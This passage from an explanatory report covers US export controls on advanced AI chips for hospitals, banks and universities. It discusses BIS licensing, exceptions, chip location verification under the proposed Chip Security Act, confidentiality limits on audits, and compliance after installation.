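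The outcome also depends on the review standard. BIS says it will decide case by case on applications to supply significant computing power to D:5 entities, but the Beijing bank's London branch still faces a presumption of denial, even if its application is complete.

### What a license may demand of the owner

BIS can attach conditions to any license. Its January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to users in China and Macau is the best published indication of what it may require of an owner.

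Some of those conditions are really for the chipmaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires proof that the exports won't delay orders from US customers. It also limits the total TPP of each product sent to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received. No hospital could supply that evidence. Other conditions concern the buyer's own machine room:

- The exporter must describe the physical security at the site.
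- The buyer must explain how it screens users, so that military, weapons-related and restricted parties can't get remote access.
- If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must list any remote customers from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone the license application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.

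Suppose a private hospital group in Shanghai wants 64 H200s for reading scans. Its supplier would have to describe the locks, cameras and login rules, but would have no remote customers to list. If the group later rented spare capacity to a start-up, the start-up might need BIS's permission to give its finished model to a customer. A hospital run by the Chinese armed forces couldn't qualify, because the policy excludes military users.

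BIS expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year, so it was probably thinking of bulk sales rather than individual hospitals. The conditions also don't apply outside China and Macau. But the Singapore bank would be wise to prepare similar descriptions before it applies for new hardware. Because it has staff who log in from Shanghai, it should expect questions about who has access.

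### The Data Center Validated End User program

A buyer that orders often might prefer to be vetted once. BIS's Validated End User (VEU) program lets suppliers ship to an approved buyer without a separate license each time. BIS extended the program to data centers in an October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024).

The program covered any country for which these chips need a license, except those in D:5. If BIS has kept that wording, Singapore and the other four added countries became eligible in November 2026.

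The application requires much more than a license application does. An applicant has to list its current and potential customers and describe its security at every site. It also needs plans for cybersecurity, for logging and monitoring, and for vetting staff, along with an estimate of the computing power each use requires. It must agree to visits by US officials. Its national government must also give assurances to the US Commerce and State Departments, which may be hard for a single hospital to obtain.

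The supply-chain requirement could be the hardest to meet. In its introduction to the rule, BIS asks for a plan that keeps out "prohibited technology", but the regulation itself requires the plan to keep out all equipment made in China. A hospital could spend months finding out where its network switches and power supplies were made.

After approval, the owner has to report to BIS every January and July on its chips, their use and its customers. BIS lists each approved data center in the EAR by name and location, which a bank may dislike if it keeps the address of its machine room private. BIS can also withdraw the status. In 2025 it did so for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK hynix, which had been in an older part of the program for more than a decade.

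It isn't clear that BIS still accepts applications to its data center program. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split the program into a "universal" version for companies from close allies and a "national" version open to companies from most countries. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that the owner of the chips should apply. If other companies ran the building or its security, they might have to give written assurances. BIS said applicants also needed a plan to meet security standards for "large-scale data center operations" or a track record of meeting them.

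When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also amended the part of the EAR that contains the VEU program. The program's original 2024 version predates the Diffusion Rule, so BIS may have restored it, but an institution should get written confirmation before it pays anyone to prepare an application.

Even if the program is open, it suits few owner-operators. BIS expected only ten applications from the 2024 rule. A company building large data centers in several countries might recover the cost, but a hospital or bank with one site that buys new chips every four or five years would do better with an ordinary license. An applicant rejected from the program can still apply for an ordinary license.

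### The exceptions that remain

A license exception lets a seller ship without applying for a license if the sale meets specified conditions. BIS allows only a few exceptions for advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) points exporters to § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) for the exceptions that may apply to Chinese-owned buyers.

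The most useful exception for an institution that already has its hardware is RPL, which covers repairs and replacement parts. If one of the Singapore bank's H200s fails, a supplier may be able to send another without a license. The original must have been exported lawfully, the exchange must be one for one, and someone must destroy or return the faulty part. The supplier can't use RPL to stock spares at the bank.

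Two other exceptions, NAC and ACA, cover certain less powerful data-center chips and workstation cards that exceed the 4,800 TPP threshold. ACA is for countries in D:1 and D:4, while NAC is for D:5 countries and Macau and requires advance notice to BIS. They could help an imaging laboratory that needs one fast card, but neither covers an H200. RPL, NAC and ACA existed before the Diffusion Rule, so its rescission alone wouldn't have ended them. But BIS amended the license exceptions in November, so the seller should check the current text.

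Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing and removed several others. The one it kept is for companies that develop and make chips, so a hospital that only uses them does not qualify.

### The exemption for small orders that BIS removed

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the clearest attempt so far to spare small buyers. It paired a worldwide license requirement with an exception for low quantities. A buyer could receive chips with up to 26,900,000 aggregate TPP per calendar year without a license, which is equivalent to 1,699 H200s or 747 of the newer B200s.

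The exception required a certification and notice to BIS. The certification mattered because the limit applied to each buyer, not each sale. If a hospital in São Paulo bought from three resellers, only the hospital could know its total for the year. Buyers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau were not eligible, so the exception would not have covered even an order of 64 by the Beijing bank's London branch.

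Small orders also didn't count toward the limits that the rule set for larger ones. The H200 figures here are approximate:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quantity exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips for most countries outside the closest allies, per country through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| "National" validated end user, per company per country by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

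The Biden White House said that most chip orders were small enough for the exception, and it specifically mentioned universities and medical institutions. The three invented institutions each have fewer than 1,699 H200s, as do Recursion and the University of Florida, the real owners whose exact GPU counts were given earlier. A hospital could have bought its servers with a signed form instead of a license application.

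The weakness was that a smuggler could sign the form too. Ten shell companies could have bought 16,990 H200s in a year by each buying up to the limit. Notice would have given BIS a record to investigate, but perhaps only after the chips had been moved elsewhere. The limit also reset each January, so one buyer could have built up 5,097 H200s over three years, a generous number for a measure meant for small users.

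There was little time to see whether the exception worked. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters didn't have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS had explained in January that the exceptions were already available, so a hospital in Kuwait, which already needed a license under the earlier rules, could briefly have used this one.

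The effect of rescinding the Diffusion Rule depended on the buyer's country. A hospital in Tokyo lost nothing, because the worldwide license requirement disappeared along with the exception. A hospital in São Paulo is worse off, because it now needs a license for a single eight-GPU server, which would have used less than half of 1 percent of the old annual limit.

BIS would find it hard to restore the exception at the same level, because that level let a buyer acquire more than twice the remote access rule's threshold each year.

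### The 2026 draft that would have sorted buyers by size

The Commerce Department considered another system based on order size in early 2026. Bloomberg reported in March that a draft rule would have required permission for AI chip exports almost everywhere. Buyers of up to 1,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest GPUs at the time, would have had a fairly simple review and some chance of an exemption. Larger buyers would have needed clearance before applying for a license. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, the host government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI.

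At about 54,000 TPP per chip, 1,000 of these GPUs equal roughly 3,400 H200s. The lowest tier was therefore about twice as large as the old annual exception, but buyers in it would still generally have had to apply. The draft would have left a hospital in São Paulo better off than it is now, but would have made one in Tokyo ask permission for a purchase that currently needs none. The department withdrew the draft the same month.

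## Proving where the chips are and who uses them

A license application or a sales form records only what the buyer promised. Once the servers are running, a regulator may want proof that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, that the buyer still holds them, and that only permitted parties use them.

Claims about where chips are, who owns them and who uses them can each be false while the other two are true. If a hospital in Bangkok moves its servers to a clinic it owns in another country, it still owns them, but they are in the wrong place. If it sells them to a dealer who keeps them running in the same rented room, they are in the right place but have a new owner. If a university gives a Shanghai company logins to its cluster, only the use has changed.

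| Claim | What a cloud provider can show | What an owner-operator can show |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where the buyer said | Serial-number lists, power bills, location software | The same, if its network allows location software |
| The buyer still holds them | Asset records, and customers paying for capacity that it couldn't supply without the chips | Asset records and insurance policies |
| Only permitted parties use them | Contracts, identity checks, invoices and access logs | Its own user accounts, job records and agreements with partners |

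Outsiders hold copies of much of the evidence showing who uses a cloud provider's chips. If the provider bills a Malaysian company for 200 GPUs, an auditor can look for the same payments in that company's accounts. A bank that runs its fraud models on its own GPUs sends no invoices, so if a manager lets a Chinese company use them and deletes the log entries, nobody outside the bank has a copy.

An owner-operator such as a bank has less to prove than a provider, though. The bank has to account for its employees and a handful of partners, while a provider may have to account for hundreds of customers whose owners it barely knows. BIS already asks more of providers in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

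An owner-operator can also offer some evidence produced by others, such as its power bills. At full load, the Singapore bank's 128 servers would use about 950 megawatt-hours of electricity a month. If half of them disappeared, the bill should fall noticeably, but it wouldn't show who was using the machines.

The best outside evidence for the third claim may come from employees. A system administrator, for example, might be the only person who knows that a supposed research partner is using most of a hospital's cluster. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

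### What is known about diverted chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), he told senators on December 3, 2026 he believed smuggling was happening.

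Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working, and it is two years old.

The numbers from court cases are firmer but much smaller. Quartz (2026) lists Justice Department cases involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million of diverted products. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million case would cover about 5,300 chips. Another case involved 600 chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. At about $283,000 each, these "chips" were probably eight-GPU servers, which would mean about 4,800 GPUs.

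None of these cases appears to have involved a working cluster owned by a bank, hospital or university. The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large Nvidia customer. US prosecutors are examining whether it took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, and it denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

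This is some evidence that institutions are low risk. A hospital that sold its GPUs could no longer use them, and many of its staff would notice. But investigators have had little reason to look at hospitals, so the lack of cases can't show that the risk is zero. It also provides almost no evidence about the third claim, because no servers go missing when a university quietly shares its cluster.

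### Certificates and serial numbers

The cheapest form of proof is a signed certificate in which the owner states where the chips are, that it still holds them and who uses them. This requires no visit or software, but a dishonest owner can sign a false certificate. Its main value is that it names a person who is responsible if the statement is false.

The owner gives the inspector an inventory listing the serial number of every server and GPU. The inspector compares it with the sales records and then with the machines themselves. Inspecting a random sample is usually enough to detect a large loss. If 13 of the Singapore bank's 128 servers were missing, an inspector who asked to see 20 chosen at random would have about a 90 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. If only one server were missing, the chance would be about 16 percent.

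A count of servers can be faked. Defendants in smuggling prosecutions announced in March 2026 allegedly staged dummy servers, according to the Washington Examiner. Someone can also peel a serial number label off one machine and put it on another.

Inspectors can take a better inventory by using the secret cryptographic key in each of Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs, including the H200. An inspector sends the GPU a random number, the GPU signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy server can't produce a valid signature. Checking a cluster of 32 servers should take a competent technician less than a day, and it doesn't require revealing anything about the patients whose scans the GPUs process.

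### Visits by BIS and independent auditors

BIS can also visit sites in person. It makes some of these end-use checks before granting a license and others after delivery. An officer typically confirms that the company exists, finds the goods, compares serial numbers and asks what the goods are for. For an owner-operator, a visit is good evidence of location and possession on that day. It is weaker evidence of use, because an officer there for an afternoon sees only running machines and the records the host chooses to show.

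US officials have no general right to enter a building in another country, so they need the owner's consent and usually the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Companies on that list can't receive goods under license exceptions, so a dispute between two governments could stop a hospital from getting replacement GPUs under the repair exception. If the delay lasts another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the more restrictive Entity List.

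BIS can visit only a small share of buyers. In the 2023 fiscal year it completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, for goods of every kind. If a tenth of those checks had concerned AI chips, BIS would have visited about 150 sites that year. Journalists reported in 2025 that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia, which contains four of the five countries BIS added in November 2026.

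The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the main bill on verifying chip locations would give BIS only enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The tasks it lists are writing regulations, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Visiting data centers isn't among them, so the budget office seems to expect companies to do most of the checking.

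Bureaucracy Times also asks how BIS will measure whether its November rule succeeds. A count of visits would be a poor measure, because BIS could raise it by visiting honest hospitals that are easy to reach.

Private auditors could make more visits than BIS can. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to send inspectors to overseas cloud providers. Its staff would know what to look for, but Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell those customers more hardware. An accounting firm paid by the institution it audits has a similar conflict, though it can lose its license for a false report.

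Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. This is convincing for a shell company with a warehouse. But a hospital can reasonably ask for a day's notice to arrange an escort, and it would struggle to borrow 32 matching servers overnight if its own were missing, especially if the inspector checked the GPUs' secret keys.

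### How a chip's reply time limits its location

A location check built into a chip's software can be run remotely. The most discussed version relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
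4. The server calculates the farthest the signal could have traveled in that time.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the possible distance between the server and the chip. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

For a landmark server in central Singapore, the results look like this:

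| Round trip | Greatest distance | Places the check can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 20 km | Singapore and the edge of Johor Bahru, in Malaysia |
| 1 ms | 100 km | More of southern Malaysia and nearby Indonesian islands |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Kuala Lumpur as well |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | All of peninsular Malaysia and parts of Thailand |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | The Chinese island of Hainan as well |

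A 10-millisecond reply doesn't show whether a server is in Singapore or Malaysia, even though moving it between the two countries usually requires a license. It does rule out China, because Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, too far for a reply that fast. The method is therefore much better at detecting smuggling into China, which worries Congress most, than at confirming the address on a license.

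The reply's delay gives only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Cables take indirect routes, and routers and firewalls add time, so a chip can seem farther away than it is. If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign the number and the server doesn't allow for this, the maximum distance grows by 200 km. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light could carry it.

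More landmark servers narrow the area. Suppose a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1 millisecond. The chip must then be within 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore, about 300 km away. If the reply to the Singapore server takes 10 milliseconds and no other server is near the chip, the authorities learn only that the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, faster than light in fiber, so a chip with a direct radio link could in theory be 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. Hainan is farther away than that, but a careful regulator would still use the larger figure. A more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and use it on an ordinary computer near the landmark server, so that the check locates that computer instead of the chip.

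The research center CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That wouldn't reliably separate central Singapore from Johor Bahru, about 20 km away, but it would be enough to show that a hospital's servers are in São Paulo and not Shenzhen.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Owners also need to know how often such a check would wrongly flag an honest site with a slow connection, but no published trial appears to give that error rate for hospitals and banks.

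### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia announced wider compliance measures on November 30, 2026. One of them will require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines communication delays with data from the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

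The requirement applies to providers that rent out Nvidia's data-center GPUs, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The Singapore bank doesn't rent out GPUs, so it shouldn't have to install the software. A university in Seoul that charges partners for spare GPU time is harder to classify, and it should ask Nvidia before its next order. An owner that doesn't have to install the software might still do so voluntarily, since a seller or licensing officer may find the result more convincing than another signed form.

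In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The software also can't establish who is using a chip. If a Shanghai company logs in to GPUs in Singapore, the GPUs will correctly report that they are in Singapore.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification for exported chips through the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

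Its supporters then attached it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. The next day, The Business Times reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

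Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version of the act in June. Negotiators may have changed it since, so an owner should check the enacted wording. The June version would require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled data-center chips that anyone exports, reexports or transfers abroad. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
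- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using reply times from a landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds reliable

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, it could accept an annual inventory from a hospital but require location software from a company that rents out thousands of GPUs.

Under the June version, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and put the requirement into force within a year. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and at the end of December 2027. Rehman objects that this is slower than the original bill, which allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. Under the longer schedule, a hospital planning to buy servers in 2027 would have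 to order them before it knew what kind of proof it must provide.

The June version exempts chips in the United States, so the hospital system in Ohio would have nothing to install. It also exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers, which would probably include a laboratory's workstation card. It doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, which could shut chips down remotely, or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but that wouldn't stop Commerce from requiring them.

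The main requirement applies to exports and transfers, so it seems aimed at future shipments. But a separate provision lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", with no cutoff date. Commerce therefore seems able to check the Singapore bank's existing 1,024 H200s, even if the bank never buys another chip. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require the companies involved in selling or guarding exported chips to supply that information.

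The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The requirements are hard to call infeasible now that Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. They can still fairly be called untested on isolated hospital networks, which are quite unlike the GPU clouds where Nvidia is starting.

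### Networks cut off from the internet

Some hospitals and banks keep sensitive systems on networks that aren't connected to the internet. A GPU on such a network can't communicate with a landmark server. The June version of the act lets Commerce require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is in a permitted place after a reasonable time for repairs. Without another way to confirm location, an isolated cluster would fail every check even when it was working as intended.

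The institution could add a gateway that passes only the random number and the signed reply, but its security team would still have to accept a new connection. The gateway would also add delay. An extra 3 milliseconds would add 300 km to the possible distance, which might not matter in São Paulo but would in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

Another option is to put a sealed landmark device inside the building. The chip's reply would then be very fast, and the network could stay isolated. Someone would still have to visit occasionally to confirm that nobody had moved the device along with the chips. For a small isolated cluster, having an auditor check the GPUs' keys in person is probably simpler than using location software.

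The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that location checks based on reply times protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is reasonable for the basic check, which needs only a random number, a signature and a time, but less clearly true of software that also collects data from the server. Records of when the GPUs are busy could show, for example, when a bank reruns its risk models after a market shock. A bank should find out exactly what the software sends before connecting anything.

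### Bank secrecy and patient confidentiality

Confidentiality is a weak reason for a hospital to refuse an inventory of its GPUs. An inspector can confirm that the hospital holds 64 GPUs from serial numbers and signed replies, without seeing any patient records, and the hospital can turn off the screens in the room.

Confidentiality is a much better reason to refuse unrestricted access to usage logs, which are the main evidence for the third claim. A hospital's logs may include file names that contain patient numbers, and a bank's logs may include the names of clients whose accounts it is investigating. Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks from disclosing customer information except in cases the law lists. European data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities and gives health data special protection.

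Some countries also restrict the inspection itself. Swiss criminal law forbids anyone from performing official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. A BIS officer, and possibly a private auditor gathering evidence for BIS, could therefore need Swiss approval before inspecting a bank's machine room in Zurich.

The institution can usually give BIS the information it needs without revealing confidential records. BIS needs to know the name and headquarters of each organization that uses the GPUs and how many GPUs it can use, but not whose scans or loan applications they processed. An auditor who has promised confidentiality could check the list of organizations against the full logs and send BIS only the list and the result. BIS would then have to rely on the auditor instead of the institution's own word.

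The June version of the act would require Commerce to propose how its regulations apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, and to allow flexibility where those laws call for it. It doesn't specify what happens when a foreign law forbids a disclosure, so a bank should raise that question when Commerce asks for comments.

### Whether existing audits could serve

Banks and hospitals already have many inspectors, and using them would be cheaper than creating new ones. But those inspectors look for different things.

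| Existing check | Are the chips there? | Does the institution still hold them? | Are all users permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual financial audit | Sometimes, from a sample | Sometimes, if the cluster is valuable enough | No |
| Information-security audit | It may cover the site but rarely counts GPUs | Partly, through the asset list | It covers access rights but not the headquarters of users' employers |
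| Bank supervisor's technology inspection | Sometimes | Sometimes | Same limit |
| Hospital accreditation | Rarely | Rarely | No |

A financial auditor cares whether an error would mislead investors. If the Singapore bank's cluster cost $40 million and the bank has $400 billion in assets, the cluster is one ten-thousandth of those assets, and the auditor might never visit it. At a small hospital, the auditor might well count the servers because they are among the most expensive things the hospital owns.

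Security auditors come closest to checking the third claim. They test whether former employees can still log in and whether the institution has approved each user. But a scientist at a Shanghai drug company who has an approved account would pass a security audit and could still count toward the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

Bank supervisors can demand records that a private auditor can't, and they are hard to deceive because they return regularly. However, they inspect banks to check that they are financially sound, not to enforce US export controls, and they usually have to keep their findings confidential. BIS would need an agreement between the US and Singapore to see the Monetary Authority of Singapore's file on a bank, for example, and Singapore might be reluctant to sign one if it meant policing its own banks for the US.

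Adding a few checks to an existing audit looks more realistic. The bank could pay its usual auditor to check the keys of a random sample of GPUs, match their serial numbers with the purchase records and check where the companies on the user list are headquartered. Accountants already do limited assignments like this, carrying out agreed checks and reporting the results without giving a general opinion. The extra work might take a few days, since the auditor already knows the bank's buildings and systems.

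Commerce could probably accept such a report under the June 2026 version of the act, which lists site audits and doesn't restrict who performs them. The rules for attestations are stricter. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed them only from US-headquartered entities and their subsidiaries. The June 2026 version also allows them from any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a foreign bank or its auditor. But the condition about keeping secure control of the chips still refers only to US-headquartered entities and their subsidiaries, so Commerce would need to explain how a foreign institution could meet it.

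With a report like this, the Singapore bank could show convincingly that it owns its 1,024 H200s and keeps them at its two sites. It could show fairly well that its own staff, including those in Shanghai, are the only users. It couldn't rule out that an employee in Shanghai runs jobs for an outside company under his own name. A cloud provider has the same difficulty with its customers' employees, so this is a poor reason to treat the bank more strictly than the provider.

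Better proof might eventually make it easier for the bank to get a license. The June version asks Commerce to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries or with fewer restrictions. Better proof would help the London branch of the Beijing bank less, because BIS would still presume against a license even if the branch could prove to within a meter where it would keep its 64 H200s.

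## Staying compliant after installation

Outside inspections are rare, so an institution has to notice for itself when a plan for its hardware raises a new export question. Most of these questions come from six events.

| Event | Duty | Who bears it | Record that shows it was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside researcher or contractor gets access | Find out whose work it is and count the computing power if a D:5 entity benefits | The institution | Access-list entry with employer, ultimate parent and GPU limit |
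| The institution rents out idle capacity | Get a license before D:5 entities' access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Tenant's ownership chart, written decision, scheduler settings |
| Servers move to another country | Get a license, or meet the terms of an exception or exclusion | Whoever sends them | License or report, shipping papers, serial numbers |
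| A failed board goes abroad for repair | Check the trip out and the trip back separately | The sender on each trip | Repair order, serial numbers of old and new boards |
| The institution sells used GPUs | Check the buyer, and get a license where one applies | The institution, as seller | Sales contract, buyer's statement of use, serial numbers |
| A foreign group buys the institution | Repeat the ownership and use tests | The institution and its new owner | Ownership charts from before and after the deal |

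### Logging in and learning how the hardware works

Running a job on a GPU is usually not an export because the hardware and software stay where they are, as BIS reasoned in its cloud computing opinions. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this applies to software on a US server only if remote users can't download it and don't receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

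A user can usually take a trained model away too. The AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, a classification for the weights of certain advanced models, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed that classification in November 2026.

Congress may still change how export controls treat remote logins. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. If the bill becomes law, BIS could require a license for some remote logins to a cluster in Ohio.

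By contrast, showing a foreign employee in Ohio controlled drawings of a GPU board is a deemed export. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If the Singapore bank showed the same drawings to a Chinese employee in Singapore, that would be a deemed reexport.

Most of what a hospital or bank knows about its GPUs isn't controlled technology. Published manuals are outside the EAR. As BIS reads the rules, confidential manuals count as "use" technology only if they cover all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A guide to installing and operating a server therefore normally doesn't qualify, but a complete set of factory service documents might.

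The deemed export exclusion in § 742.6 may not remove the need for a license, because BIS may control the same technology for another reason. The simplest precaution is to ask the vendor for the ECCN of any confidential document before sharing it.

Passwords need care for the same reason. The EAR require authorization to share a password if the sender knows that doing so will release technology that needs a license. Sharing a login that only runs scan-reading software doesn't raise this issue, but it could if the login also opens the vendor's confidential design files.

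An institution's access list should include the contractors that remotely manage its cooling and power, even if they never run a computing job. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that US data centers attract foreign adversaries partly because they contain controlled chips and depend on control systems that outsiders can manipulate.

### Moving servers and sending them for repair

Sending a server to a sister company abroad requires the same permission as selling it there. The sender has to check the destination, the recipient's headquarters and the planned use again, even if none of these raised a problem when the hardware first arrived.

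An internal notice period for moving hardware helps, because a facilities team may arrange shipping before anyone checks the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to require some pre-approved buyers to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. An owner-operator could require the same notice from its own staff, though a move that needs a license may take longer.

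Repairs are easy to overlook because the hardware is supposed to come back. If one of the Singapore bank's boards fails, the rules depend on the location of the repair shop:

| Repair shop | Trip out | Trip back to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not a reexport, so no US license | An export that needs a license or an exception |
| Taiwan, with no D:5 parent | A reexport that normally needs no license | A reexport that needs a license or an exception |
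| Shenzhen | A reexport to China that needs a license or an exception | A reexport that needs a license or an exception |

The repair exception, RPL, may cover the board's return from the United States or Taiwan if the bank bought it lawfully. The bank also has to check Singapore's export rules before the board leaves. A dead board is probably still controlled until someone destroys it, because TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak performance, not on whether a particular board works.

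The bank can send the board to the United States for repair without paying the 25 percent US tariff on certain advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the tariff doesn't apply to chips imported for repair or replacement there. The repair order should say that the board is coming in for repair and list its serial number, so that customs officers don't mistake it for a new import.

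### Selling used GPUs

The hospital in Ohio can sell its retired H200s to a US dealer without a license, unless it knows the dealer will ship them somewhere forbidden. It should ask who the final user will be, because used-equipment dealers rarely keep what they buy. If the hospital ships the servers abroad itself, it has to apply the rules in force on the day of shipment. BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the United Arab Emirates, for example, so advice from before then about selling to Dubai may be wrong.

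The Singapore bank has less freedom:

- **Selling to a Singapore hospital** is an in-country transfer and needs a license, even if the hospital is across the street.
- **Selling to a US-owned company in Singapore** can qualify for the exclusion, but the bank then has to file the report. BIS has posted instructions for these reports and warns that they may change.
- **Shipping the servers to a US buyer** isn't a reexport, so it needs no US license.
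- **Destroying them** needs no license either. The bank should get a certificate listing each serial number, because otherwise it can't show that it didn't sell them.

An owner may also discover that its supplier sold it the chips without a required license. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, interprets the May 2026 relief for bona fide operators as covering data centers that received such chips. BIS includes "disposal" among the activities these operators may continue. That might include resale, but relying on that is risky because a sale transfers the chips to someone else. Under § 764.5 of the EAR, the owner can ask BIS for permission to deal with unlawfully exported goods.

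### Mergers and takeovers

A takeover can change the result of several tests, even if no server moves. If a group in Shanghai bought the Singapore bank, the headquarters test would apply to the bank's later purchases. The bank's two linked sites would also be over the threshold on a literal reading of the remote access rule, because the bank itself would be a D:5 entity. It is unclear whether a takeover counts as a transfer, so the parties should ask BIS before closing.

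A sale to a buyer from a friendly country can also create a license requirement. If a US company sells its Singapore subsidiary to a Japanese group, the subsidiary can no longer use the exclusion for US-owned companies. It would need a license for its next server, and for a replacement GPU if License Exception RPL didn't apply.

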